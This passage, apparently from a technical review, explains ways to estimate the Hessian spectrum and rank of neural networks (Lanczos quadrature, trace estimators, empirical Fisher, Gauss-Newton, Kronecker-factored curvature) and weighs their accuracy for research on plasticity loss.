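For example, the two-weight network from the previous section has loss ½(*ab* − *y*)² and gradient (*b*(*ab* − *y*), *a*(*ab* − *y*)). For *v* = (1, 0), the number in step 2 is *ab*² − *by*, and its derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are *b*² and 2*ab* − *y*. At *a* = *b* = 1 and *y* = −1, these are 1 and 3, the first column of the Hessian. Recovering the whole matrix this way would take one product per weight, or 92,410 products for the perceptron, but the methods below need far fewer.

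Each Hessian-vector product takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) gives this computation as proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters. Storing the result takes one number per parameter, which for the perceptron is 370 kB, compared with 34 GB for the full Hessian.

An alternative uses only ordinary gradients. It moves the weights a short distance ε along *v*, then the same distance the other way, and compares the two gradients:

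*Hv* ≈ [*g*(θ + ε*v*) − *g*(θ − ε*v*)] / (2ε).

Approximating a Hessian-vector product by finite differences takes two gradient calculations. A very small step size ε magnifies rounding errors, while a large one mixes in curvature from points away from the current parameters.

### From products to eigenvalues

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude by repeatedly multiplying a random vector *v* by *H* and rescaling it to length one each time. Each multiplication stretches the component along the corresponding eigenvector more than the others, so that component comes to dominate and *v*ᵀ*Hv* approaches the eigenvalue. In the example above, whose eigenvalues are 4 and −2, starting from (1, 0) gives successive estimates of 1, 2.8, 3.65 and 3.91. Convergence is slow when the two largest eigenvalues have similar magnitudes. Baveja and colleagues used about 100 steps to estimate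 sharpness.

The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same products by keeping information from all of them. It starts from a unit vector *q*₁. At step *k* it computes *Hq*ₖ, subtracts the parts that lie along *q*ₖ and *q*ₖ₋₁, and rescales what remains to get *q*ₖ₊₁. The subtraction and rescaling coefficients form a small matrix *T* whose non-zero entries all lie on or next to the diagonal. After *m* steps, *T* is an *m* × *m* matrix, and computing its eigenvalues takes almost no time. The largest and smallest of them soon come close to the largest and smallest eigenvalues of *H*.

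In exact arithmetic, the vectors *q*ₖ would all be orthogonal. Rounding errors gradually spoil this, and the algorithm then finds the same eigenvalue several times, which would inflate a count of eigenvalues. *Flatness is a False Friend* prevents these duplicates by subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier ones, which requires keeping the earlier vectors in memory. For ResNet-18, 100 vectors take up about 4.4 GB.

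Stochastic Lanczos quadrature turns *T* into an estimate of the whole spectrum. Each eigenvalue ℓⱼ of *T* receives a weight ωⱼ, the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights sum to one. For any smooth function *f*,

Σⱼ ωⱼ*f*(ℓⱼ) ≈ *q*₁ᵀ*f*(*H*)*q*₁,

where *f*(*H*) has the same eigenvectors as *H* but eigenvalues *f*(λ). If *q*₁ points in a random direction, the right-hand side equals, on average, the mean of *f* over all *P* eigenvalues of *H*. The *m* weighted points therefore act as a coarse histogram of the spectrum, and averaging over several random starts makes it more accurate.

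Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) explained this existing method to a machine-learning audience in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*. They replace each point with a narrow bell curve to get a continuous density. The software library *PyHessian* (2019) does the same calculation and also computes the largest eigenvalues and the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues). Prakash and colleagues used it to estimate the spectra used for their epsilon-ranks.

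The Lanczos method avoids storing the Hessian but can still take more computation than the training it monitors. A hundred Lanczos steps from one random vector take about as much computation as 200 gradient calculations over the chosen examples. Training on a Continual ImageNet task for 20 passes takes the equivalent of only 20 gradient calculations over its training images, so measuring the spectrum on all of those images at the start of every task would take about ten times as much computation as the training. Measuring less often or on fewer images reduces the computation.

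### Why a count near zero is hard

The earlier example matrix has eigenvalues 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Starting from a vector with equal weight on all six eigenvectors, two Lanczos steps summarise its spectrum with two points, 14.47 with weight 0.255 and 2.21 with weight 0.745. The table compares several measures computed from these points with their true values.

| Measure | True value | Estimate from two steps |
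|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared eigenvalues | 342 | 342 |
| Participation ratio of squared values | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| Entropy rank | 3.83 | 3.95 |
| Eigenvalues above 2.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Eigenvalues above 2.3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The smooth measures are already accurate to within about 4%, but the count is too high or too low by a factor of two, depending on where the cut-off falls. Running *m* Lanczos steps reproduces the averages of all powers of the eigenvalues up to 2*m* − 1, so it gives good estimates for any function close to a polynomial of that degree. A count corresponds to a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, which no low-degree polynomial approximates well. The count's error stays small only if few eigenvalues lie near the cut-off.

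Most eigenvalues of a neural network's Hessian lie near zero, where Lanczos methods resolve them poorly. Suppose the eigenvalues run from −10 to 200 and Lanczos takes 100 steps. Its points are then about two units apart on average, although they are closer together near the ends of the range. Applying a cut-off of 0.03 requires much finer resolution. Lewandowski and colleagues reject Lanczos methods for this reason, because the methods find the smallest and largest eigenvalues efficiently but not the middle bulk, which can determine the rank. They estimate rank from per-example gradients instead. Baveja and colleagues do the same, although they use Hessian-vector products to measure sharpness.

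Smoothing the points into a density adds another error. In Prakash's Permuted MNIST network, at least 2.77 million eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix are exactly zero. If smoothing replaces each eigenvalue with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, 16% of each curve centered at zero lies above a cut-off of 0.03. The density would then include about 440,000 curved directions that do not exist, or about 3,700 if the standard deviation were 0.01.

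An epsilon-rank obtained this way depends on the smoothing width and the number of Lanczos steps as well as on the network. Comparisons between tasks can still be informative if these settings stay fixed. The large changes that Prakash and colleagues report are much easier to trust than small differences in a count.

The random starting vectors are a lesser problem. If the true count is *k*, they cause a relative error of about √(2/*k*) in an estimate from one vector, or 1% when *k* is 20,000.

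### A participation ratio from random vectors

The participation ratio of the squared eigenvalues avoids both Lanczos and the problem of a cut-off. It equals

PR = (tr *H*²)² / tr *H*⁴,

where tr stands for the trace, so tr *H*² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues and tr *H*⁴ the sum of their fourth powers. Random vectors can estimate both traces.

If each entry of *v* is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of *v*ᵀ*Av* is the trace of *A*, for any square matrix *A*. This is because *v*ᵀ*Av* is the sum of *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ over all *i* and *j*. The product *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ is always 1 when *i* = *j*, and otherwise averages to zero because it is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace.

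Setting *A* to *H*² gives *v*ᵀ*H*²*v*, which is the squared length of *Hv*. Setting it to *H*⁴ gives the squared length of *H*²*v*, which is *H* times the vector *Hv*. Two Hessian-vector products per random vector thus supply both estimates. The two-weight example, with its eigenvalues of 4 and −2, shows the whole calculation:

| *v* | *Hv* | Squared length | *H*²*v* | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
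| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 32 | (16, 16) | 512 |
| (1, −1) | (−2, 2) | 8 | (4, −4) | 32 |
| Average | | 20 | | 272 |

The other two sign patterns give the same lengths. The averages match the exact sums, 4² + 2² = 20 and 4⁴ + 2⁴ = 272, so the participation ratio is 20²/272, or about 1.47.

The trace of *H* itself takes only one product per vector, but it is a poor guide to rank because eigenvalues of opposite sign cancel. In the example, the trace is 2 and would rise to 4 if the eigenvalue of −2 became zero, even though the loss would then have one fewer curved direction. A Hessian with 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 of −1 has a trace of zero and a participation ratio of 2,000.

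The number of random vectors needed depends on the participation ratio (PR) being estimated. If the vectors have normally distributed entries, one vector gives tr *H*² with a relative error of about √(2/PR). This error is 4% if PR is 1,000 but 100% if PR is 2, in which case reducing it to 10% takes 100 vectors. If a few eigenvalues dominate, it is more efficient to find them with Lanczos and use random vectors for the remainder.

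A more serious limitation is that fourth powers make the ratio insensitive to weakly curved directions. Suppose a Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 1. Its participation ratio is 12.1. If all 10,000 smaller eigenvalues fell to zero, the ratio would drop only to 10. Prakash and colleagues connect this kind of collapse with plasticity loss.

The entropy rank of the same Hessian would fall from about 7,200 to 10. It too can come from stochastic Lanczos quadrature. If *S* is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, then

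entropy rank = exp(ln *S* − (1/*S*) Σᵢ |λᵢ| ln |λᵢ|).

Both sums are easier to estimate than a count because they involve continuous functions of the eigenvalues, but they are harder to estimate than powers because |λ| has a kink at zero. The entropy rank seems the better compromise for tracking the loss of many weak directions, though the plasticity studies described so far have not used it on the full Hessian.

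Using the Gauss-Newton matrix *G* takes less computation because, under the usual losses, it has no negative eigenvalues to distort its trace. One product *Gv* per random vector *v* is enough to estimate both tr *G*, from *v*ᵀ*Gv*, and tr *G*², from the squared length of *Gv*. The ratio (tr *G*)²/tr *G*² uses squares of the eigenvalues where the previous ratio used fourth powers. For the spectrum with ten large eigenvalues and 10,000 small ones, it is 1,100, and it falls to 10 when the small ones vanish.

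### Mini-batch noise

The Hessian of the training loss is an average over all the training examples, but researchers usually compute it on a sample. The trace of *H* comes out right on average, because positive and negative errors cancel. The trace of *H*² comes out too high, because squaring makes every error positive. For a random batch of *B* examples,

average of tr *H*_B² = tr *H*² + *V*/*B*,

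where *H*_B is the Hessian on the batch and *V* is the variance of a single example's Hessian, summed over all its entries. If tr *H*² is 100 and *V* is 10,000, a batch of 100 gives 200 on average and a batch of 1,000 gives 110.

If *H*₁ and *H*₂ come from independent batches, the inner product of *H*₁*v* and *H*₂*v* averages to tr *H*² without the extra term. Estimating the fourth power this way takes four batches, two for each vector in the inner product. On small benchmarks such as Continual ImageNet, the simplest solution is to use every training image.

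Lanczos must use the same batch at every step. Changing the batch would change the Hessian, and the resulting tridiagonal matrix *T* would not describe any of the Hessians used. Because the batch is fixed, its sampling noise remains in the spectrum and tends to spread eigenvalues that should be at zero.

In practice the spread can be small. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, compared spectra of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, on two samples of its training data, one 30 times as large as the other, and found no meaningful difference. This result is about the overall shape of the spectrum, so it is weaker evidence that a count of eigenvalues just above zero would be stable.

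The noise in mini-batch gradients is also related to curvature, but it cannot simply replace the Hessian. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) find that the noise covariance follows the average of the squared per-example Hessians rather than the average Hessian.

### Curvature in models with billions of parameters

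Granziol and Juarev designed their method for large models, whose weights must be split across several GPUs. Each GPU shifts its own share of the weights by ε along *v*, and ordinary training code computes the two gradients that each Hessian-vector product needs. The product then takes only a little vector arithmetic, and the Lanczos steps add only 1% to 2% to the time.

On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen language model, one Hessian-vector product over a batch of 80 texts took 22 seconds on eight processors, each using up to 75 GB of memory. HessFormer, the comparison method, took 90 seconds for a batch of 32. At 22 seconds per product, computing a spectrum from ten random vectors with 100 Lanczos steps each would take about six hours. Storing 100 Lanczos vectors in 16-bit precision would take 6.4 TB, more than ten times the memory the eight processors used in total.

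The largest model whose spectrum Granziol and Juarev estimated was OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They used 64-token passages from Wikipedia and ran ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalizing the vectors. The spectrum included very large negative eigenvalues, so the loss could still fall steeply along some directions. They call the plot only indicative because they do not know the model's training data.

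Ten steps from one random vector produce at most ten points to represent 120 billion eigenvalues. These points can show the extent of the spectrum and roughly how its weight is distributed, but not how many eigenvalues lie just above zero, so this measurement does not yield a useful rank.

Numerical error also limits the count. On Pythia-160M, outlying eigenvalues appeared when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers. An unsuitable ε could thus make a low-rank Hessian appear to have many curved directions. By contrast, storing the Lanczos vectors in 16-bit precision changed the spectra only slightly.

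Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) avoid Hessian-vector products in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. They note that exact products often fail with fast attention software such as Flash Attention, which does not implement second derivatives. The finite-difference method avoids this problem, but iterative solvers can still take hundreds of steps.

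Kalra and colleagues compute their measure, critical sharpness, from the update that the optimiser is about to make. They double or halve the learning rate until they have bracketed η_c, the smallest value at which the step would increase the loss. They then narrow the bracket by repeated halving and report 2/η_c. This usually takes five or six forward passes, with no extra gradients. In saved versions of OLMo-2 language models with up to 7 billion parameters, they found that sharpness kept rising during training, as it does in small networks.

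Critical sharpness does not give a rank either. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it equals

Σᵢ *c*ᵢ²λᵢ / Σᵢ *c*ᵢ²,

where *c*ᵢ is the component of the gradient along the *i*-th eigenvector. This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. If the gradient lies equally along two directions with eigenvalues 100 and 1, the result is 50.5, whether the remaining directions are all curved or all flat. It indicates how large a step training can tolerate, which the previous section found to be a poor explanation of plasticity loss on its own.

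Prakash and colleagues measured Hessian epsilon-ranks on much smaller networks, such as the perceptron with 2.8 million parameters and a residual network for Incremental CIFAR. Measuring a participation ratio on a far larger model looks feasible. At the speed Granziol and Juarev report, the 20 products needed for ten random vectors would take about seven and a half minutes on the 32-billion-parameter model. The ratio would mostly reflect the largest eigenvalues, and relating it to plasticity would also require a sequence of tasks.

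Hessian-vector products can also be used to test approximations that need less compute, many of which assume that weights in different layers barely interact. Prakash and colleagues make this assumption when they derive their regulariser. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a 600-million-parameter Qwen model by a random vector, then repeated the product with the vector set to zero outside one layer. If layers did not interact, the two products would agree within that layer. Averaged over the model's 28 layers, the difference between them was 94% as long as the full product, and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.31. A layer's own weights therefore account for only about a tenth of the product's squared length.

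The disagreement looked even worse in a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on code, with a relative error of 121% and a cosine near zero, but numerical error probably contributes to this result. A layer's own contribution and that of the other layers come from independent parts of the random vector, so they should be at right angles on average. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the relative error and the cosine would then add up to about 1 if the products were exact. They add up to 0.98 for the Qwen model but 1.47 for the DeepSeek model. The cosine was much higher in the DeepSeek model's last transformer block than in the others.

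## Substitutes built from gradients and layer statistics

Lanczos methods blur the eigenvalues near zero, which often determine the rank. Other methods replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix and compute that matrix's whole spectrum. Two such matrices are the empirical Fisher, built from the gradients of individual examples, and Kronecker-factored curvature, built from each layer's inputs and gradients. Both avoid the blurring, but their ranks can differ from the Hessian's.

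### One gradient per example

Lewandowski and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss separately for each of *M* examples. These gradients are the columns of a *d* × *M* matrix *G*, where *d* is the number of weights in the network. (This *G* is not the kernel of the earlier sections.) The empirical Fisher is *GG*ᵀ, a *d* × *d* matrix, the same size as the Hessian.

The product in the other order, *G*ᵀ*G*, is only *M* × *M* and has the same non-zero eigenvalues, by the argument that linked the kernel to the Gauss-Newton matrix. For instance, suppose there are two examples and three weights, and the gradients are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Then *G*ᵀ*G* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and eigenvalues 3 and 1, while the larger matrix *GG*ᵀ has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0.

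With 1,000 examples and 1 million weights, *GG*ᵀ has a trillion entries and takes up 4 TB in single precision, while *G*ᵀ*G* has a million entries and takes up 4 MB. The gradients take up 4 GB. At the speed assumed earlier, 10 trillion operations per second, finding all the eigenvalues would take about a day and a half for the large matrix and a fraction of a millisecond for the small one. Forming the small matrix takes longer than decomposing it, but still well under a second.

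Each entry of *G*ᵀ*G* is the inner product of two examples' gradients, so a low rank means that these gradients span only a few independent directions in weight space.

The measured rank cannot exceed *M*, so it can miss a real decline. If the number of curved directions in a network falls from 50,000 to 5,000, a sample of 1,000 gradients may be linearly independent both before and after, giving an exact rank of 1,000 each time. The effective rank falls only when the sampled gradients become nearly dependent or very unequal in length.

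Using one gradient per example also leaves out directions that the Gauss-Newton matrix can include. In a ten-class classifier trained with cross-entropy, each example adds at most one direction to the empirical Fisher but can add up to nine to the Gauss-Newton matrix. The maximum is nine rather than ten because raising all ten outputs by the same amount leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

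### Does the substitute keep the flat directions?

Lewandowski and colleagues justify the substitute with an argument about null directions, the vectors a matrix maps to zero. They say that a null direction of the Hessian has zero curvature and is orthogonal to every per-example gradient, so it must also be a null direction of the empirical Fisher.

The argument is correct for the Gauss-Newton matrix under squared error or cross-entropy. The curvature this matrix gives along *v* is a sum of nonnegative contributions, one per example, so if the total is zero, each contribution is zero. Moving along *v* then leaves each example's predictions and loss unchanged to first order, so the gradient of that loss has no component along *v*. The rank of the empirical Fisher is therefore at most the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix on the same examples.

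For the full Hessian the argument can fail, because the residual term can cancel the Gauss-Newton term. The two-weight network from earlier, with output *ab* and loss ½(*ab* − *y*)², is enough to show this. Suppose that it has learned the target 1 with *a* = *b* = 1, and the target then changes:

| New target | Curved directions of the Hessian | Gradient | Direction kept by the empirical Fisher |
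|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | none |
| −1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (−2, −2) | (1, 1) |

When the new target is 3, the gradient points along the Hessian's null direction, (1, 1), which is also the direction the network has to move in to learn the task. The Hessian and its substitute both have rank 1, so comparing their ranks would suggest perfect agreement, even though the directions they span are at right angles.

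Exact cancellation like this is a coincidence, but partial cancellation is more plausible, particularly at the start of a task, when the errors and hence the residual term are large. Lewandowski and colleagues measure at that point.

The null-direction argument doesn't cover curved directions, so even where it holds, the empirical Fisher can miss them. In the first row, the target is unchanged and the loss is curved along (1, 1), but the gradient is zero, so the empirical Fisher is also zero.

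### Weighting by the errors

This disappearance is central to the case against the empirical Fisher made by Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. For a network with one output, squared error and errors *r*ₙ, they compare

- the Gauss-Newton matrix, Σₙ ∇*f*ₙ∇*f*ₙᵀ, and
- the empirical Fisher, Σₙ *r*ₙ² ∇*f*ₙ∇*f*ₙᵀ,

where ∇*f*ₙ is the gradient of the output on example *n*. As the network fits its data, the first matrix approaches the Hessian and the second approaches zero.

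Shrinking every error by the same factor wouldn't change the threshold rank, which is relative, but uneven errors do change it. If 1,000 examples have output gradients of equal length, all at right angles, the Gauss-Newton matrix has a threshold rank of 990. If ten of those examples have an error of 1 and the other 990 have an error of 0.01, the ten supply 99.02% of the sum of the empirical Fisher's eigenvalues, and its threshold rank is 10. The network's outputs are still as adjustable as they would be with equal errors.

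The true Fisher averages the same outer products as the empirical Fisher, but over labels drawn from the network's own predictions, and it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for the usual losses. Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher converges to the true Fisher only if the model can represent the process that generated the data and there is enough data for the model's capacity. High accuracy is not sufficient, although supporters of the empirical Fisher often argue that the two matrices converge when the model fits the data well. In the paper's logistic-regression examples, the matrices agreed for a correctly specified model that was 73% accurate, but could differ badly for misspecified models that were at least 85% accurate. Training on random labels with a network large enough to memorise them almost necessarily violates the second condition.

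Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but describe it as an objection to using the empirical Fisher in second-order optimisers. They reply that inner products between per-example gradients have been useful for studying generalisation and learning dynamics. However, Kunstner and colleagues also criticise using the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian in empirical studies of neural networks, and they consider wrong conclusions from such studies more worrying than a poor optimiser.

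Measuring just after a task switch makes the objection less serious, because many examples then have large errors, but the errors still differ in size. In a two-class task, a confident network that knows nothing about the new classes still gets about half the labels right by chance, and those examples contribute almost no gradient. The measured rank could therefore fall towards half its maximum just because the network had become more confident.

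Confident mistakes have the opposite effect. If a classifier with one output gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999, the example's weight is about 0.998 in the empirical Fisher and 0.001 in the Gauss-Newton matrix. As an earlier section showed, such an error shrinks far faster than its initial curvature suggests. The empirical Fisher may then be a better guide to early learning than the Hessian, but it would be measuring how varied the gradients are, not curvature.

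### The true Fisher and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in nearly all cases. An unbiased estimate of it takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher. It uses the same gradient calculation, but with each real label replaced by one drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities.

But an unbiased estimate of a matrix can give a very biased estimate of its rank. Suppose a two-class network is 99.9% confident on each of 1,000 examples, again with output gradients of equal length at right angles. On average, sampling gives one example the unlikely label. If exactly one example gets it, that example contributes 99.9% of the sum of the estimated matrix's eigenvalues, so the estimate has a threshold rank of 1, while the Gauss-Newton matrix has a threshold rank of 990. Sampling more labels per example reduces this error but takes more computation.

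The Gauss-Newton matrix itself needs no random labels. Lewandowski and colleagues say that its singular values cannot be computed efficiently, because the matrix of second derivatives in the middle prevents the switch to a smaller product. The square root that Prakash and colleagues use to link the kernel to the Gauss-Newton matrix gets round this. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, give a suitable factor explicitly for cross-entropy. If *p* is the list of predicted probabilities, it is

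*S* = diag(√*p*) − *p*√*p*ᵀ, with *SS*ᵀ = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ.

Backpropagating each column of *S* gives each example one vector per class instead of a single gradient. For 1,000 examples and ten classes, the small matrix is 10,000 × 10,000 and takes 400 MB, but storing all the vectors for a network with 1 million weights takes 40 GB. Using 100 examples reduces this to 4 GB, the same as 1,000 ordinary gradients, so keeping every vector within the same memory means using a tenth as many examples.

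### The test on reduced MNIST

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the approximation on the shrunken MNIST images described earlier, which have 36 values each. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units, or about 3,600 parameters if every layer has biases. The labels changed from task to task, as in their other experiments, and the network lost plasticity with both ReLU and leaky ReLU.

At the start of each task, they computed the effective rank of the exact Hessian and of three approximations: the empirical Fisher, the true Fisher with one random label per example, and the Gauss-Newton matrix. They divided each rank by its largest possible value, then scored each approximation by the absolute difference between its normalised rank and the Hessian's.

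The empirical Fisher estimated the normalised rank most accurately in the first few tasks, while plasticity was being lost. In later tasks, after plasticity had fallen, the estimate was less accurate but still followed the overall trend. It stayed close to the true normalised rank throughout with ReLU, but only during the decline with leaky ReLU.

This is reasonable support for using the empirical Fisher to detect the beginning of a decline, but weaker support for claims about what happens afterwards. For example, Lewandowski found that leaky ReLU networks never regained their lost curvature on the larger benchmarks. That finding depends on later tasks and on leaky ReLU, and the approximation was less reliable for both.

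The scoring also makes agreement hard to interpret, because the two ranks have different denominators. Suppose the Hessian has 900 curved directions out of 3,600, or 25%, and the gradients of 1,000 examples span 250 directions, also 25%. If another 1,000 examples add no new directions, the estimate drops to 12.5% although neither the network nor its Hessian has changed. Absolute differences also make large relative errors look small when ranks are low. An estimate of 4% for a true value of 2% is off by only two percentage points but is double the true value.

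The network in the main MNIST experiments had about 335,000 parameters, over 90 times as many as the small network used in the test. A sample of 1,000 gradients could cover at most 28% of the directions in the small network and 0.3% in the large one. The test therefore doesn't show how well the approximation works at the scale where researchers need it.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) in 2015 for use in optimisers. It treats each layer separately and can approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix, the true Fisher or the empirical Fisher. When it approximates the empirical Fisher, it has the same weighting by errors.

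The Kronecker product *A* ⊗ *B* replaces each entry *a*ᵢⱼ of *A* with the whole block *a*ᵢⱼ*B*. These products arise naturally because the gradient of a fully connected layer's weights combines the layer's input with the gradient at its output. Dangel and colleagues show that the layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is exactly

(1/*N*) Σₙ Σₖ (*a*ₙ*a*ₙᵀ) ⊗ (*b*ₙₖ*b*ₙₖᵀ),

where *a*ₙ is the layer's input on example *n*, and *b*ₙₖ is the result of backpropagating the *k*-th column of *S* to the layer's output. KFAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages:

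*A* ⊗ *B*, with *A* = (1/*N*) Σₙ *a*ₙ*a*ₙᵀ and *B* = (1/*N*) Σₙ Σₖ *b*ₙₖ*b*ₙₖᵀ.

Prakash and colleagues call *A* the input covariance and *B* the gradient covariance, although the formulas don't subtract the means. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, *A* and *B* together take up 8 MB, compared with 4 TB for the full block.

The spectrum is just as easy to obtain. If *Au* = α*u* and *Bv* = β*v*, then (*A* ⊗ *B*)(*u* ⊗ *v*) = αβ(*u* ⊗ *v*). The eigenvalues of the product are therefore all the products of one eigenvalue from each factor. Such a product is non-zero only when both its factors are, which gives

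rank(*A* ⊗ *B*) = rank(*A*) × rank(*B*).

The rank of *A* is the feature rank of the layer that supplies the inputs. If *B* has rank 50 and the feature rank falls from 500 to 100, the approximate rank of the block falls from 25,000 to 5,000. Prakash and colleagues use this relationship to connect the two measures, which plasticity research had mostly treated as competing.

The identity also holds for entropy rank, participation ratio and stable rank when they are computed from the eigenvalues of *A* and *B*. The eigenvalues of *A* are proportional to the squared singular values of the feature matrix, so the matching feature rank must also use squared singular values. The identity fails for epsilon-rank, which Prakash and colleagues use for the Hessian. If *A* and *B* both have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.05, each has an epsilon-rank of 2. Their product has eigenvalues 1, 0.1,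 0.1 and 0.01, so its epsilon-rank is 3 rather than 4.

### What the rank identity assumes

*Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022) traces KFAC to two assumptions that make the Fisher matrix block-diagonal and each block a single Kronecker product. The single product is exact if the entries of *a*ₙ*a*ₙᵀ are uncorrelated with those of Σₖ *b*ₙₖ*b*ₙₖᵀ. Prakash and colleagues note that this condition holds in deep linear networks with squared error. In other networks, the single product is an approximation.

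KFAC can overstate the rank of a layer's block. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the data contain two examples. One has input (1, 0) and backpropagated vector (1, 0), and the other has (0, 1) for both. The exact block has rank 2, with one direction for each example. But *A* and *B* are each half the identity matrix, so KFAC gives the block rank 4. The extra directions come from pairing each example's input with the other's backpropagated vector, which never occurs in the data.

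Errors in the exact rank always go this way. Every direction in the true block is a combination of the vectors *a*ₙ ⊗ *b*ₙₖ, all of which lie in the column space of *A* ⊗ *B*. Hence, without any assumption of independence,

rank of the layer's Gauss-Newton block ≤ rank(*A*) × rank(*B*).

A low feature rank therefore limits the rank of the next layer's block. A high feature rank allows a high block rank but doesn't guarantee it, so Prakash and colleagues need the approximation to infer the second from the first.

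The limit can also be too loose to be informative. In the Permuted MNIST network, each hidden layer has 1,000 units, and the measured rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix cannot exceed 20,000. With a feature rank of 100 and a gradient rank of 1,000, the limit on one layer's block would be 100,000, five times the highest rank that could be measured. The limit is much tighter in the output layer, where *B* has only ten rows, so the block's rank is at most 1,000 when the feature rank is 100.

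In a block-diagonal matrix, weights in different layers don't interact. In the two-weight network with *a* = *b* = 1, each layer has one weight, and the Gauss-Newton matrix is all ones, with rank 1. Ignoring the interaction between the layers gives the identity matrix, which has rank 2. Prakash and colleagues cite a 1988 finding that second derivatives between layers are close to zero in practice. But in the language-model measurements by Granziol and Juarev described earlier, a layer's own weights accounted for only about a tenth of the squared length of a Hessian-vector product, which suggests otherwise.

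There is little direct evidence on whether the KFAC rank follows the Hessian rank over a sequence of tasks. Lewandowski's comparison did not include KFAC. Prakash and colleagues use KFAC to justify their regulariser, but they measure the spectra with stochastic Lanczos quadrature.

Measurements that reuse software written for KFAC optimisers may also rely on outdated factors after a task switch. These optimisers recompute *A* and *B* only at intervals, because curvature usually changes slowly during training. A task switch changes the data at once, so a measurement needs new factors computed from the new task.

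### Diagonal and low-rank approximations

A diagonal approximation of the Hessian keeps the curvature along each individual weight and sets all other entries to zero. Its rank is the number of weights whose own curvature isn't zero, which is usually nearly all of them. If every entry of a square matrix with a million rows is 1, the matrix has rank 1, but its diagonal approximation has rank 1 million. A diagonal approximation can therefore reveal weights that a dead unit has cut off from the output, but not weights that are redundant because they all have the same effect on the output.

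Low-rank approximations have the opposite defect because they fix the maximum rank in advance. An approximation that keeps 100 directions cannot distinguish a Hessian with 500 curved directions from one with 50,000. Lewandowski and colleagues reject these methods because using them would mean assuming the rank they are trying to measure.

The same objection applies in part to the empirical Fisher, whose rank cannot exceed *M*. But its columns are a sample of the data rather than a selection of the strongest directions, so their dependence on one another is still informative. If the measured rank is close to *M*, the sample is too small.

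The table compares the methods for a network with 1 million weights and ten outputs, using 1,000 examples. For the Kronecker row, the weights form a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The low-rank method keeps 100 directions. Memory figures are for single precision.

| Method | Main cost | Cap on rank | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | 4 TB matrix | 1,000,000 | Nothing |
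| Empirical Fisher | 1,000 gradients (4 GB), 4 MB matrix | 1,000 | Residual term, examples already fitted, all but one direction per example |
| True Fisher, one random label each | 1,000 gradients (4 GB), 4 MB matrix | 1,000 | Residual term, most directions per example; adds sampling noise |
| Gauss-Newton | 10,000 vectors (40 GB), 400 MB matrix | 9,000 with cross-entropy, 10,000 with squared error | Residual term |
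| Kronecker-factored | Two factors, 8 MB in total | rank(*A*) × rank(*B*), at most 1,000,000 | Residual term, interactions between layers, dependence between inputs and gradients |
| Diagonal | 4 MB | 1,000,000, usually almost reached | All interactions between weights |
| Low-rank | 100 vectors (400 MB) | 100 | Every direction beyond the first 100 |

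## Measuring only the final layer's Hessian

Researchers can compute an exact Hessian for some of the weights instead of approximating the Hessian of all of them. Bekal and colleagues did this for the output layer, whose block of the full Hessian is small and has a simple formula. The formula also shows that the block's rank is largely a measure of feature rank.

### The formula

Let *h*ₙ be the *d* activations of the last hidden layer for example *n*, which form one row of the feature matrix Φ. Let *W* be the output weights, with one row for each of *c* outputs. (Adding a constant 1 to every *h*ₙ takes care of the biases.) The outputs are

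*z*ₙₖ = Σⱼ *W*ₖⱼ*h*ₙⱼ.

The derivative of *z*ₙₖ with respect to *W*ₖⱼ is *h*ₙⱼ, which doesn't depend on *W*, so all the second derivatives of the outputs are zero. The residual term therefore vanishes, however large the errors are, and the block equals its Gauss-Newton part. By the chain rule, the entry for the weights *W*ₖⱼ and *W*ₗᵢ is the average over examples of [*C*ₙ]ₖₗ*h*ₙⱼ*h*ₙᵢ, where *C*ₙ again contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. In matrix form,

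*H*_out = (1/*N*) Σₙ *C*ₙ ⊗ *h*ₙ*h*ₙᵀ.

This is the exact layer formula from which KFAC starts, with the two factors swapped, which only changes the order of the weights.

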